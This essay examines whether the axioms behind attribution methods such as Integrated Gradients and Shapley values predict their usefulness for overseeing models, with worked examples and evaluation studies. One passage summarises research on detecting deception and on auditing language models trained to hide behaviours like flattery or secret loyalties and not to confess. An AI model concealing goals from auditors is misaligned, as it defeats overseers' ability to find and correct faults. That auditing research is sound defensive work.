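# Do axiomatic justifications predict which interpretability methods help oversight?

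## Attribution methods, their axioms and the tasks of oversight

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output on a single input by giving each part of that input, such as a pixel, a word or a column of a table, a number for its contribution to the output. The numbers form a heat map over the picture for a network that labels photographs, or a short list of contributions from factors such as income and age for a model that scores loan applications. Developers use them to debug models, and auditors use them to look for decisions that depend on race or gender.

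Dozens of methods exist, and they often disagree. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (identical orderings would give 1). For an ordinary network, there is no known correct explanation to check them against. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) found that every empirical test they could think of could not separate errors from altering the data, errors of the model and errors of the attribution method. They therefore chose axioms, properties that a method must have for every model and every input, and looked for a method that provably has them.

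Sarpong and Commey describe an emerging consensus in biomedical work that favours methods that satisfy certain axioms exactly rather than approximately. A proof about these methods cannot settle the empirical question of whether they also help an overseer, meaning the engineer, auditor or software agent who has to find out what is wrong with a model.

### Four methods on one small model

Suppose a model with two input features computes F(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂ + x₁. For the input (2, 1), the output is 2·1 + 2 = 4. How much of the 4 belongs to each feature?

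The simplest candidate is the gradient, ∂F/∂xᵢ, which measures how fast the output changes as feature i changes. Here ∂F/∂x₁ = x₂ + 1 = 2 and ∂F/∂x₂ = x₁ = 2, so the gradient gives (2, 2). To get shares of the output rather than rates, gradient times input multiplies each rate by the size of the feature, xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ, and gives (4, 2). These numbers sum to 6, although the output is 4, because the product term x₁·x₂ adds 2 to the output and gradient times input credits the full 2 to each feature.

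The other two methods need a baseline, which is a reference input or a distribution of inputs that represents the absence of the features. For image networks, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image. In the small model, the natural choice is (0, 0), where F = 0.

Integrated Gradients (IG), the method they introduced, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and multiplies the average by the change in each feature:

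IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The line passes through (2α, α) at a fraction α of its length, and the two partial derivatives there are α + 1 and 2α. Their averages over the line are 3/2 and 1. IG multiplies these averages by the changes in the features, 2 and 1, to give (3, 1). For a real network, software approximates the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that a sum over 20 to 300 points is usually within 5% of the exact value.

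The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the joint winnings of a group of players. The features are now the players. The method needs a value function v(S), a rule for what the model outputs when only the features in a set S are present. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, study a simple rule under the name Baseline Shapley: present features keep their values from the input, and absent ones take their values from the baseline. In the example v(∅) = 0, v({1}) = F(2, 0) = 2, v({2}) = F(0, 1) = 0 and v({1, 2}) = 4. Now add the features one at a time. If x₁ comes first it adds 2, and x₂ then adds another 2. If x₂ comes first it adds nothing, and x₁ then adds 4. Averaging over the two orders gives 3 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. For n features in the set N, the general formula is

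φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the fraction is the chance that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order. The exact sum requires up to 2ⁿ evaluations of v. SHAP, the family of tools that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built around the Shapley value, therefore includes approximations such as KernelSHAP, which fits a weighted regression to a sample of feature subsets.

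IG and the Shapley value agree on this model, but not on all models. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), IG gives (1, 0), because x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the input, while the Shapley value gives (½, ½). Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these answers is somewhat subjective.

### The axioms

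Write Aᵢ(F) for the attribution that a method gives to feature i of the input x, for the model F and the baseline x′.

Completeness means that the attributions add up to the change in output: Σ Aᵢ(F) = F(x) − F(x′). Game theorists call this efficiency, and Lundberg and Lee call their version local accuracy. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, add that completeness gives the size and sign of each attribution a meaning, since an attribution of −0.2 then stands for a contribution that lowered the output by 0.2. IG satisfies completeness because integrating a function's gradient along a path gives the function's total change. In the example, IG's attributions sum to 3 + 1 = 4, which equals the change in output, while those of gradient times input sum to 6.

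Sensitivity is a weaker requirement than completeness. If the input x and the baseline x′ differ only in feature i, and F(x) ≠ F(x′), then feature i must receive a nonzero attribution, Aᵢ(F) ≠ 0. Any complete method satisfies this, because the one changed feature has to receive the whole difference in output. The gradient does not, as Sundararajan and colleagues show with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 between the baseline 0 and the input 2, but the function is flat from x = 1 onwards, so the gradient and gradient times input are both zero at 2. Large networks flatten out in the same way once they are confident, so the problem also arises in practice.

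Dummy covers the opposite error by requiring that Aᵢ(F) = 0 if F never changes with xᵢ. (Sundararajan and colleagues call it Sensitivity(b).) If the small model had a third input that the formula ignored, all four methods would assign it zero. Dummy seems to protect an overseer from false alarms, but for the Shapley value this protection depends on the value function v. Some versions of SHAP fill in absent features with averages over the data points that match the features present. Sundararajan and Najmi construct a data set with two features, x and y, and a model that computes y² and ignores x. Only one rare data point has x = 5, and it also has y = 5, so x = 5 implies y = 5. At that point the method splits the credit evenly and gives x 11.25, half of the rise from the average output of 2.5 to 25. Shapley's axioms still hold for v, but not for the model. If x were a protected attribute such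 as gender, an auditor would wrongly conclude that the model uses it.

Symmetry requires interchangeable features to receive equal attributions, since nothing in the model distinguishes them. If swapping xᵢ and xⱼ never changes F, and xᵢ = xⱼ in both the input and the baseline, then Aᵢ(F) = Aⱼ(F). The example is not symmetric because of its extra x₁ term, but the product x₁·x₂ is, and at the input (1, 1) both IG and the Shapley value give (½, ½) for it.

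Under linearity, the attribution for a weighted sum of models is the same weighted sum of their attributions: Aᵢ(aF + bG) = a·Aᵢ(F) + b·Aᵢ(G). This is most obviously useful for a system that averages several models. It also lets us split the example into its two terms. IG gives (2, 0) for x₁ alone and (1, 1) for the product x₁·x₂, which add up to (3, 1), as before.

Finally, implementation invariance means that if F(x) = G(x) for every x, then Aᵢ(F) = Aᵢ(G) for every feature i. For example, x₁·x₂ + x₁ and x₁·(x₂ + 1) are the same function, so they should get the same attributions. Two training runs can likewise end in different weights that compute the same function. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which pass credit backwards through a network layer by layer, do not always satisfy this axiom. Both use finite differences in place of gradients, and the chain rule, which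 makes gradients independent of the intermediate steps, does not hold for finite differences. Sundararajan and colleagues present two small networks that give the same output for every input but get different attributions under each method.

Implementation invariance, the last of these axioms, can help or hinder oversight. Two networks that give the same output for every input behave identically, so a difference between their explanations looks like noise. But someone looking for a hidden aim may want to know how a network computes its output, and a method that satisfies the axiom must give the same explanation however the output is computed.

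The four methods compare as follows.

| Method | Result for F at (2, 1) | Completeness | Sensitivity | Dummy | Symmetry | Linearity | Implementation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 2) | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Gradient times input | (4, 2) | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Integrated Gradients | (3, 1) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Baseline Shapley | (3, 1) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

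Much of the prestige of IG and SHAP rests on proofs that some bundle of such axioms leaves only one method standing.

### What overseers try to find

An oversight task here is one with a checkable answer about a model's faults. The most familiar is finding bugs. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) sort bugs by whether they enter through the training data, the model's weights or the inputs at test time. To plant a data bug, they trained a classifier on birds that always appear against sky and dogs that always appear against bamboo. The attributions should therefore fall on the background, so they scored each heat map by its similarity to a mask that covers only the background. For wrongly labelled training examples, they compared an image's heat map from a model that had learned the correct label with its heat map from a model that had learned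 the wrong one. If the two look alike, the method is unlikely to expose the error. They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers and rate, on a five-point scale, whether they would recommend each model for sale. The testers succeeded if they rejected the broken models and recommended the sound one.

The bird classifier's background is an example of a spurious feature, something the model relies on although it should not. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, study the harder case in which the overseer does not know what to look for. In one of their set-ups, a model estimates age from X-rays of the hand, and a hospital tag marks every image from one age group. To verify that a model relies on the tag, they add it to images that lack it and count how often the prediction jumps to the tagged group.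 Above 85% the model counts as spurious, and a model that stays below 10% for every planted signal and every class counts as normal. They then score a method in three ways:

- Known-signal detection: on tagged images, does the spurious model's heat map single out the tag?
- Cause for concern: on images without the tag, do the heat maps of the spurious and the normal model look the same? If so, an overseer who has never seen the tag gets no warning.
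- False alarm: on tagged images, does the normal model's heat map look like that of the spurious model, even though the normal model ignores the tag?

A method can do well on the first measure and badly on the other two, so claiming that it "detects spurious features" means little without specifying the measure.

Bias is easy to test for, because one can swap the group that a text mentions. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, do this for models that detect hate speech. They replace, say, "Muslim" with "Christian" or "Jewish", and define the individual unfairness of a prediction as the size of the change in predicted probability. An attribution method succeeds if the weight it puts on the group word correlates with this unfairness across texts. The paper treats choosing the fairest of several models as a separate task. It is separate because it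 requires scores to be comparable between models, which ranking predictions within one model does not.

Deception is much harder to score. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss strategic deception, the systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. Testing a detector requires examples that are certainly deceptive and examples that are certainly honest, and they argue that researchers do not have enough of them. Suppose a developer trains a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. The model may be trying to mislead Alice, or it may have acquired a reflex, and the transcript alone does not show which. Similarly, a model that lies inside a fictional scenario may only be playing a part.

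One way round the difficulty is to plant a behaviour and test whether an investigator can name it, leaving intent aside. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to confess. The investigator, itself a language model, questions the target, works through 25,000 tokens of text and writes ten guesses. Another model then judges whether any guess matches the planted behaviour. The researchers repeat this 16 times for each target and each set of tools. A tool's uplift is the success rate with that tool minus the rate with ordinary chat alone.

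Uplift is a stricter standard than whether a heat map highlights the right place. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence about the hidden behaviour but still did not help the investigator, who overlooked the evidence or could not tell it from noise. Uplift is the measure that ultimately matters for oversight, but heat-map scores are easier to collect and make up most of the evidence on attribution methods.

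### What it would mean for an axiom to predict success

An axiom predicts success on a task if methods that satisfy it do better on that task than methods that don't, other things being equal. It can fail to do so even if every proof about the axioms is correct. Suppose that in the small model x₁ is the size of a tumour and x₂ is a watermark that the model should ignore. Gradient times input violates completeness, but its attributions of (4, 2) reveal the watermark as plainly as IG's (3, 1), and both methods rank the features in the same order. Now suppose the overseer picks a baseline image that also contains the watermark, so that x′ = (0, 1). IG and Baseline Shapley then both give (4, 0). The watermark gets no attribution, even though the attributions sum to F(2, 1) − F(0, 1) = 4 and every axiom in the table holds.

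So a method can break an axiom without becoming less useful for oversight, or satisfy all of them and still not help. Theorems also show that methods that are both complete and linear can do no better than guessing on certain questions about a model. Methods that satisfy a given axiom could still do better on average across the models and faults that overseers actually meet. Finding out whether they do requires data, and the data are hard to interpret for several reasons.

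Few attribution methods are independent enough to compare. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona and colleagues (2017) proved conditions under which gradient times input, IG, DeepLIFT with its Rescale rule and a common variant of LRP coincide or approximate one another. For example, the LRP variant reduces to gradient times input on networks that have no constant terms and use only max(0, z) as their nonlinearity. On such a network, the gradient is also constant along the line from a zero baseline to the input, so IG gives the same numbers too, and an experiment could not distinguish the three methods.

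*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) gives a more general result for methods that satisfy completeness, dummy and linearity and that react smoothly to small changes in the model. The attributions of any such method differ from the gradient times (x − x′) by at most L·d·M/2, where d is the number of features, M is the largest curvature of the model and L measures how strongly the attributions react. If the model is linear, M is zero and all such methods give the same attributions. In the example, every method with a baseline agrees with gradient times input on the linear part, x₁, and all the disagreement comes from the product. The bound is loose for a sharply curved network with thousands of pixels, so it does not prove that methods agree in practice. But where a model is close to linear, there is very little for a test of these axioms to detect.

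Methods also tend to satisfy or fail several axioms together. In the table above, the same two methods lack completeness and sensitivity. Sarpong and Commey's larger table separates the two axioms in a few places. For example, occlusion, which covers up part of the input and records how the output changes, has sensitivity but not completeness. But many of the best-known methods differ in several axioms or in none. Sarpong and Commey credit exact Shapley values, KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP (a fast version for decision trees), IG and its variant Expected Gradients with all six axioms, and guided backpropagation, an older heat-map method, with none. If IG beats guided backpropagation at finding watermarks, the result doesn't show which of the six axioms is responsible, or whether any of them is. Which axioms a method satisfies is also open to dispute. Sarpong and Commey list DeepLIFT as implementation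 invariant under its Rescale rule in one table and as only conditionally so in another, whereas Lundstrom and Razaviyayn say it fails the axiom because of the 2017 counterexample. Sarpong and Commey also don't mark the gradient as satisfying symmetry, although a symmetric function has equal partial derivatives wherever the two features have equal values.

Sarpong and Commey count five choices that vary between attribution methods: the value function, the baseline, the path, the way of perturbing inputs and the rule for passing credit through the layers. Later processing matters too. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, so many methods produce a long list of attributions per word, which must then be reduced to one. Wang and colleagues tried both the average and the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares), and within the same method the average did considerably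 worse at flagging biased predictions. The average preserves completeness up to a constant factor. The norm discards the signs and so loses both completeness and linearity, yet it did better at the task. A results table that lists only "Integrated Gradients" does not show which version was tested.

The cleanest evidence would come from comparing two methods that use the same baseline and processing and differ only in whether they satisfy one axiom. Gradient times input and IG with a zero baseline come close, but they differ in both completeness and sensitivity. IG also averages gradients over many points, while gradient times input uses the gradient at one, so a better score for IG might come from the averaging rather than from completeness.

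## What the uniqueness theorems establish

In 2017, the tests for comparing attribution methods were poor. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss two. In the first, a researcher alters the pixels the method scored highest and measures how far the model's score drops. A better method should cause a larger drop, but the score may also drop just because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. In the second, the researcher draws a box around the object and measures how much of the attribution falls inside it. This test penalizes a method for highlighting the surroundings even if the network uses them. In a picture of a cabbage butterfly, for example, integrated gradients also highlighted the leaf, which counts as an error whether or not the network relies on leaves.

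An overseer faces the same ambiguity. When a heat map highlights a watermark, either the model uses the watermark or the method has assigned credit to the wrong feature. If a proof could rule out the second possibility, every odd attribution would be evidence about the model. Sundararajan and colleagues conclude that the axiomatic approach does rule it out. This is the best argument for axioms, but it works only if the axioms cover every way a method can mislead.

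### How the axioms lead to Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues begin by eliminating rivals with two axioms, sensitivity and implementation invariance. Besides the gradient, guided backpropagation and deconvolutional networks, two older ways of passing a signal back from the output to the pixels, fail sensitivity. Consider the small network

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))

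For any fixed x₁ above 1, the output falls steadily as x₂ rises from 0 to x₁ − 1. But the signal sent back to x₂ is negative, and both methods discard negative signals, so they assign x₂ an attribution of zero for every input. An overseer using them to look for a feature that suppresses an alarm would miss it.

DeepLIFT and LRP avoid this problem but fail implementation invariance. The network

g(x₁, x₂) = max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

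computes the same function as f with the subtraction in a different place. At the input (3, 1), with baseline (0, 0), both networks output 1. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g, while IG gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. The violation is real, although in this case it would hardly mislead anyone, since the signs and the ranking are the same.

Many other methods also pass both tests, so Sundararajan and colleagues need a second step to single out IG. They define a path method as one that follows some route γ(t) from the baseline to the input, which need not be straight, and adds up the gradient times the movement of each feature:

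Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(t))/∂xᵢ · γᵢ′(t) dt

For the product x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0), a path that raises x₁ first and then x₂ gives the two features credit of (0, 1). The reverse order gives (1, 0), and the straight line gives (½, ½). "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" claims that path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and that IG is the only path method that also preserves symmetry. Its argument for the second claim is that a path that isn't straight must at some stage move one feature ahead of another. One can then build a symmetric function that changes only during that stage, and the two features receive unequal credit for it.

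The Shapley value satisfies the same axioms but is not a rival under this definition, because it averages over n! routes, each changing one feature at a time. Sundararajan and colleagues object to it mainly on practical grounds. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so even one route takes 10,000 calls to the network. The routes also pass through mixtures of the input and the baseline that may be unlike anything in the training data.

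### The Shapley theorem and its proof

Shapley's theorem of 1953 says that for value functions with v(∅) = 0, exactly one rule satisfies completeness, symmetry, dummy and linearity. Sarpong and Commey sketch the proof, which is short. For each nonempty set T of features, define a unanimity game u_T, whose value is 1 if all the members of T are present and 0 otherwise. The axioms settle how to divide the credit in such a game:

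- By dummy, features outside T get nothing.
- By symmetry, the members of T get equal amounts.
- By completeness, these amounts sum to 1, so each member gets 1/|T|.

Every value function can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of the 2ⁿ − 1 unanimity games. Linearity then determines its attributions from those of the unanimity games.

The model F = x₁·x₂ + x₁ at the input (2, 1) illustrates the proof. With baseline (0, 0), v({1}) = 2, v({2}) = 0 and v({1, 2}) = 4, so v is 2 times the game for {1} plus 2 times the game for {1, 2}. Feature x₁ gets all of the first 2 and half of the second, and x₂ gets the other half, so the attributions are (3, 1), as before. Without completeness, the equal shares of a game could add up to something other than 1, which is how the semivalues arise.

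Lundberg and Lee's theorem for SHAP reaches the same formula from different axioms. Besides completeness, it requires that a missing feature gets zero attribution and that a feature's attribution does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every subset. Both theorems take v as given, so someone must decide what the model outputs when a feature is absent before either theorem applies.

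### Repairing the proof for Integrated Gradients

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) found a more basic problem with the theorem for IG. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*, they showed that the first of the two claims is false as stated. Sundararajan and colleagues had taken it from a 2004 cost-sharing theorem by Eric Friedman, in which F(x) is the cost of meeting several customers' demands. More demand never lowers the cost, so F never decreases, and no customer's share is negative. A neural network's output can fall as a feature rises, so an attribution method for networks has to allow negative attributions.

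Once it does, routes that double back also satisfy the four axioms. Suppose F = x₁·x₂, with features between 0 and 1, baseline (0, 0) and input (½, ½). The route raises x₁ to 1, raises x₂ to ½, then lowers x₁ to ½. The attributions are (−¼, ½). They sum to the output of ¼, as completeness requires, but x₁'s attribution is negative even though raising x₁ never lowers the output. No average of monotone routes, in which each feature only moves towards its final value, can give this result.

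The same route shows that completeness doesn't always imply sensitivity. For F = x₂·(1 − x₁) at the input (0, 1), only x₂ differs from the baseline, but the route assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁ and nothing to x₂. Completeness does imply sensitivity for methods such as IG and Baseline Shapley, which give zero to any feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline.

Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no attribution be negative if the output never falls as features move from the baseline towards the input. To prove the repaired theorem, they add a steep linear function to the network so that the sum never decreases, apply Friedman's result to the sum, and use linearity to remove the added function. The repaired theorem is weaker than the original claim because it shows only that methods satisfying completeness,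 linearity, dummy and the new axiom are averages over monotone paths, a class that contains both IG and Baseline Shapley.

The second claim also fails. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that symmetry restricts a method only when two features have equal values in both the input and the baseline. A method can therefore use curved paths in all other cases and still preserve symmetry. They call their counterexample artificial and see no reason to abandon straight paths, which remain the simplest choice.

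Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then proved four corrected theorems. Each adds a condition that singles out IG, and Baseline Shapley satisfies none of these conditions.

| Axioms kept | Condition that singles out IG | Where Baseline Shapley differs |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | The method follows a single monotone path, and changing a feature's units (say, Fahrenheit to Celsius) leaves its attribution unchanged | It averages over many paths |
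| Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, invariance to units | Proportionality: if F depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, attributions are proportional to the features' values | For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (1, 2), it gives (10, 17), and IG gives (9, 18) |
| Completeness, linearity, dummy | Symmetric monotonicity: if one feature's gradient is never smaller than another's, even in a different model, its attribution per unit of change is not smaller either | In the same example, the gradients are equal, but x₁ gets 10 per unit and x₂ gets 8.5 |
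| None | For a product of powers, credit is proportional to the exponents, and close polynomial approximations of a model get close attributions | It splits a product equally, whatever the exponents |

For networks with sharp corners, such as those built from max(0, z), the third theorem also needs either non-decreasing positivity or a version of its main condition that does not use derivatives. The invariance to units in the first row closes the gap Lerma and Lucas found, because it requires the route to have the same shape for every input and baseline.

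Proportionality, one of the new conditions, makes sense when investors put money into a common fund, because dollars are interchangeable. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it looks less natural for a machine-learning model. They think a single best attribution method is unlikely, and they suggest treating each special condition as a description of when IG is preferable. Engineers relied on IG between 2017 and 2022 while its uniqueness proof was faulty. The corrections did not change the numbers IG produces, so its heat maps were no more or less useful after the repair.

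### Two complete answers for one function

The function F = x₁²·x₂, at the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), illustrates the last row of the table. On the straight line from the baseline to the input, both features equal α, so the partial derivatives are 2α² and α². Their averages are 2/3 and 1/3, so IG gives (2/3, 1/3). For Baseline Shapley, v is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. Each feature adds 1 if it comes second and nothing if it comes first, so the result is (½, ½), which also sums to 1.

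The Shapley value treats x₁ and x₂ as interchangeable here although the model is not symmetric. Shapley's symmetry axiom concerns the value function v, which records only the model's output when each feature is fully present or fully absent. At those four points, x₁²·x₂ and x₁·x₂ have the same values, so any method that depends only on v gives both models the same attributions. IG also depends on the model's output between those points, where the exponent matters. With x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂, IG would give x₁ a share of 100/101, and the Shapley value would still give it half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal split naive.

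The equal split is naive only for some purposes. It works well if the overseer wants to know which feature's removal would bring the output to zero, since removing either one does. IG is better for showing which feature the output responds to more strongly, since doubling x₁ quadruples the output and doubling x₂ only doubles it. Both methods would flag x₂ if it were a watermark.

### Choosing the baseline and the value function

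Someone who has chosen the Shapley value still has most of the decisions to make. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the ways of applying it differ in how they use the model, the training data and the context of the explanation. They wrote in one version of their abstract that the different results make the uniqueness theorem "meaningless", and in the published version that they make it "inapplicable". The second word is fairer, because the theorem is true of each value function separately but doesn't help in choosing one. Their own proposal, Baseline Shapley, has a uniqueness theorem that covers the model as well as the game, but the user still has to supply the baseline.

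A baseline can hide a feature completely in a bias audit, just as it did in the watermark example. Suppose a linear scoring model adds 10 points for men, with gender coded as 1 for men and 0 for women, and the baseline is zero for every feature. Gender then gets an attribution of 10 for each man and 0 for each woman, so an auditor who looks only at rejected women sees no sign of bias. If the developer reverses the coding, the same model gives men 0 and women −10. Every axiom holds in both cases. (Invariance to units does not help, because it assumes the baseline is converted along with the input, and here the baseline stays at zero.) Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, note that a baseline of average values gives the same attribution under either coding. But that baseline can hide features too. In their example, height and weight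 both get zero because the person is average in both.

One can also replace the single baseline with a distribution. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) distinguishes three versions of SHAP. Baseline Shapley uses a single baseline, conditional SHAP fills in absent features from data points that match the present features, and interventional SHAP draws absent features from the data regardless of which features are present. Each version can explain either one prediction or the model as a whole.

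The interventional and conditional versions of SHAP agree in general only if the features are independent. Chen and colleagues find that, even in a linear model, conditional SHAP can assign a nonzero attribution to a feature the model doesn't use. That attribution may be useful to an auditor who wants to know whether decisions track the feature through a proxy, such as a postcode that reveals ethnicity. Interventional SHAP assigns zero to unused features, but it queries the model on combinations of features that may never occur.

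Another choice is which output to explain. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, computed Shapley values for the probability, the log-odds and the final yes-or-no decision of the same model. The explanations disagreed on the signs of some features and on which feature mattered most. *The Explanation Game* criticises the literature for dwelling on the axioms while offering little justification for the games it applies them to. There are enough options that one experiment gave analysts eight Shapley variants.

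### Justifying an explanation by definition or by performance

Sarpong and Commey, writing in July 2026, know all this and still defend axioms as the main way to compare methods, for three reasons. First, an axiom is a theorem about the method, so it holds for any data set or network. Second, axioms show why two explanations disagree. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed and amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. Third, axioms can be used to prove that methods that look different are the same. For example, KernelSHAP reproduces the exact Shapley value if it uses all feature subsets.

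They do not claim that axioms remove the need for judgement. They write that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method" and propose a ten-item checklist so that studies report their baselines, value functions and other choices. They even say that every characterisation of IG fixes the path in advance. That is too strong, because three of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's four theorems do not assume a path.

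For oversight, the first two reasons are weaker than they look. A property that holds for every model cannot by itself show how often a method will find the faults that occur in real models. And when an experimenter has planted the fault, the question of which explanation is correct has a definite answer. If the planted fault makes the model rely on a hospital tag, and one method highlights the tag while another highlights the bone, the overseer can tell which method is correct without choosing among axioms. The third reason is stronger, because a proof that two methods coincide makes it unnecessary to test both.

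Taimeskhanov and Garreau object to the axioms themselves. They show that completeness and dummy together fully determine the attributions for a model that uses only one feature, and they call the pair overly restrictive. Small changes to the axioms quickly cause problems. For example, requiring completeness without a baseline produces a contradiction. They therefore keep only linearity. Their construction starts with functions that are 1 inside a box and 0 outside, lets the user decide how to attribute those, and builds every other model as a sum of these functions. The attribution for a feature is then a weighted average of the model's output over the input space, and choosing a method means choosing the weights.

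In their simplest version for two features between 0 and 1, the attribution for x₁ is the average output when x₁ keeps its value and x₂ varies. For x₁²·x₂ at (1, 1) this gives (½, ⅓), which sums to 5/6, so completeness fails. Dummy also fails, because for a model that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, the method still gives x₂ the average output, ½. An overseer who trusted that number would suspect a feature that has no effect. This is a good argument for keeping dummy, or at least for subtracting the average output first.

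The proposal lets one choose the weights by how well they perform. Taimeskhanov and Garreau do this for linear models, where the right answer is known. They work out which weights maximise recall, the share of features with large coefficients that also receive large attributions. The best weights generally depend on the model, and finding them requires knowing the true answer, which an overseer doesn't.

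In *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) distinguish methods whose inventors assert what an explanation is from methods justified by their usefulness on some outside task. LRP belongs to the first kind, because its inventors define an explanation as a sum of terms, one for each part of the input. Grad-CAM, which makes coarse heat maps from a network's late layers, belongs to the second, because its inventors defended it by how well it locates objects. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues find that the justification for IG rests mainly on sensitivity and implementation invariance rather than on the explanations themselves.

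A method can start from a definition and still be useful or useless for a given job, so we can judge IG by whether it finds bugs. Mattioli and colleagues warn that testing a method by the standards of another school can be meaningless, but they also accept that one can validate LRP's usefulness within a scientific field.

The original IG paper contains an example of this. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that predicts how molecules behave and noticed that several atoms received identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours. This led them to a flaw in the architecture, which had not fully combined the information about atoms with the information about pairs of atoms. The discovery was a success for oversight, but it's hard to credit IG's special axioms for it, because gradient times input should also give identical attributions to two atoms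 that the network treats identically.

### Testing axioms by experiment

A proof covers the method as written down, but software often computes an approximation. Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, therefore tested axioms experimentally. They started with an image of random noise and a network trained to recognise everyday objects, and used optimisation to create two small patches. The first patch activates one class, say "lemon". The second activates a different class but leaves the "lemon" output almost unchanged, whether or not the first patch is present. An attribution for "lemon" should then assign no importance to the second patch. They repeated this for 1,000 images and scored how much attribution fell on the irrelevant patch, so lower scores are better.

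The methods with proofs scored poorly (lower is better). IG scored 0.534, and DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to the Shapley value for deep networks, scored 1.03, worse than the plain gradient at 0.835. Grad-CAM scored 0.135. Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the smallest region that preserves the prediction, had the best score, 0.047.

IG provably satisfies dummy, but it can still fail the test by Khakzar and colleagues because they tested a different property. Their patch has no effect when added or removed whole, but IG's straight line passes through images in which both patches are half faded in, and there the second patch may well matter. For example, in the function F = x + x·z·(1 − z), switching z between 0 and 1 never changes the output, yet at (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0), IG gives z an attribution of −1/6, while Baseline Shapley gives it zero. The patches were also not perfectly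 inert, since removing them changed the output by about 7% on average. The experiment does not refute the theorem about IG, but it shows that the theorem does not rule out a false alarm that an overseer would care about, because the overseer usually wants to know what happens when the whole patch is gone.

Other tests in the same study reversed some of the rankings. When either of two patches was enough to produce the same output, Extremal Perturbation tended to highlight only one, so an overseer who used it to look for watermarks could remove one and miss the other. Guided backpropagation divided its attributions most evenly between the two patches, but it also highlighted the irrelevant patch in the first test, so Khakzar and colleagues caution against interpreting the even split as fairness.

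*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) uses "axiom" in yet another sense. Its axioms are conditions on a mechanistic interpretation, which is a description of a network's internal computation as a program that people can read. They apply to one description of one network, and each allows an error rate ε, which the researchers estimate on test inputs. Two axioms require the description to predict the network's internal state after each stage, one when the description runs from the beginning and the other when it starts from the network's actual state one stage earlier. The other two require the network's output to stay the same when someone replaces one stage, or all the stages up to some point, with the corresponding part of the description.

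This is nearly the opposite of implementation invariance, because a description that satisfies these axioms for one network may fail them for another that produces identical outputs in a different way. That makes the approach more promising for finding hidden computations, but it requires new work for every model.

Palumbo and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, to decide whether a logical formula with ten clauses and five variables can be true. They found that its first layer reads the clauses and that 34 neurons in its second layer check the formula against different true-or-false assignments. They compared two descriptions of these neurons. The simpler one, in which a neuron fires if any assignment on a list makes the formula true, mispredicted the internal state for about 31% of formulas. A more complex one based on decision trees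 was wrong for about 18%. But when they replaced the real neurons with each description, the simpler one changed the network's final answer in 0.3% of cases and the more complex one in 1.3%. Which description is better therefore depends on whether the goal is to predict the network's internal state or to preserve its answers.

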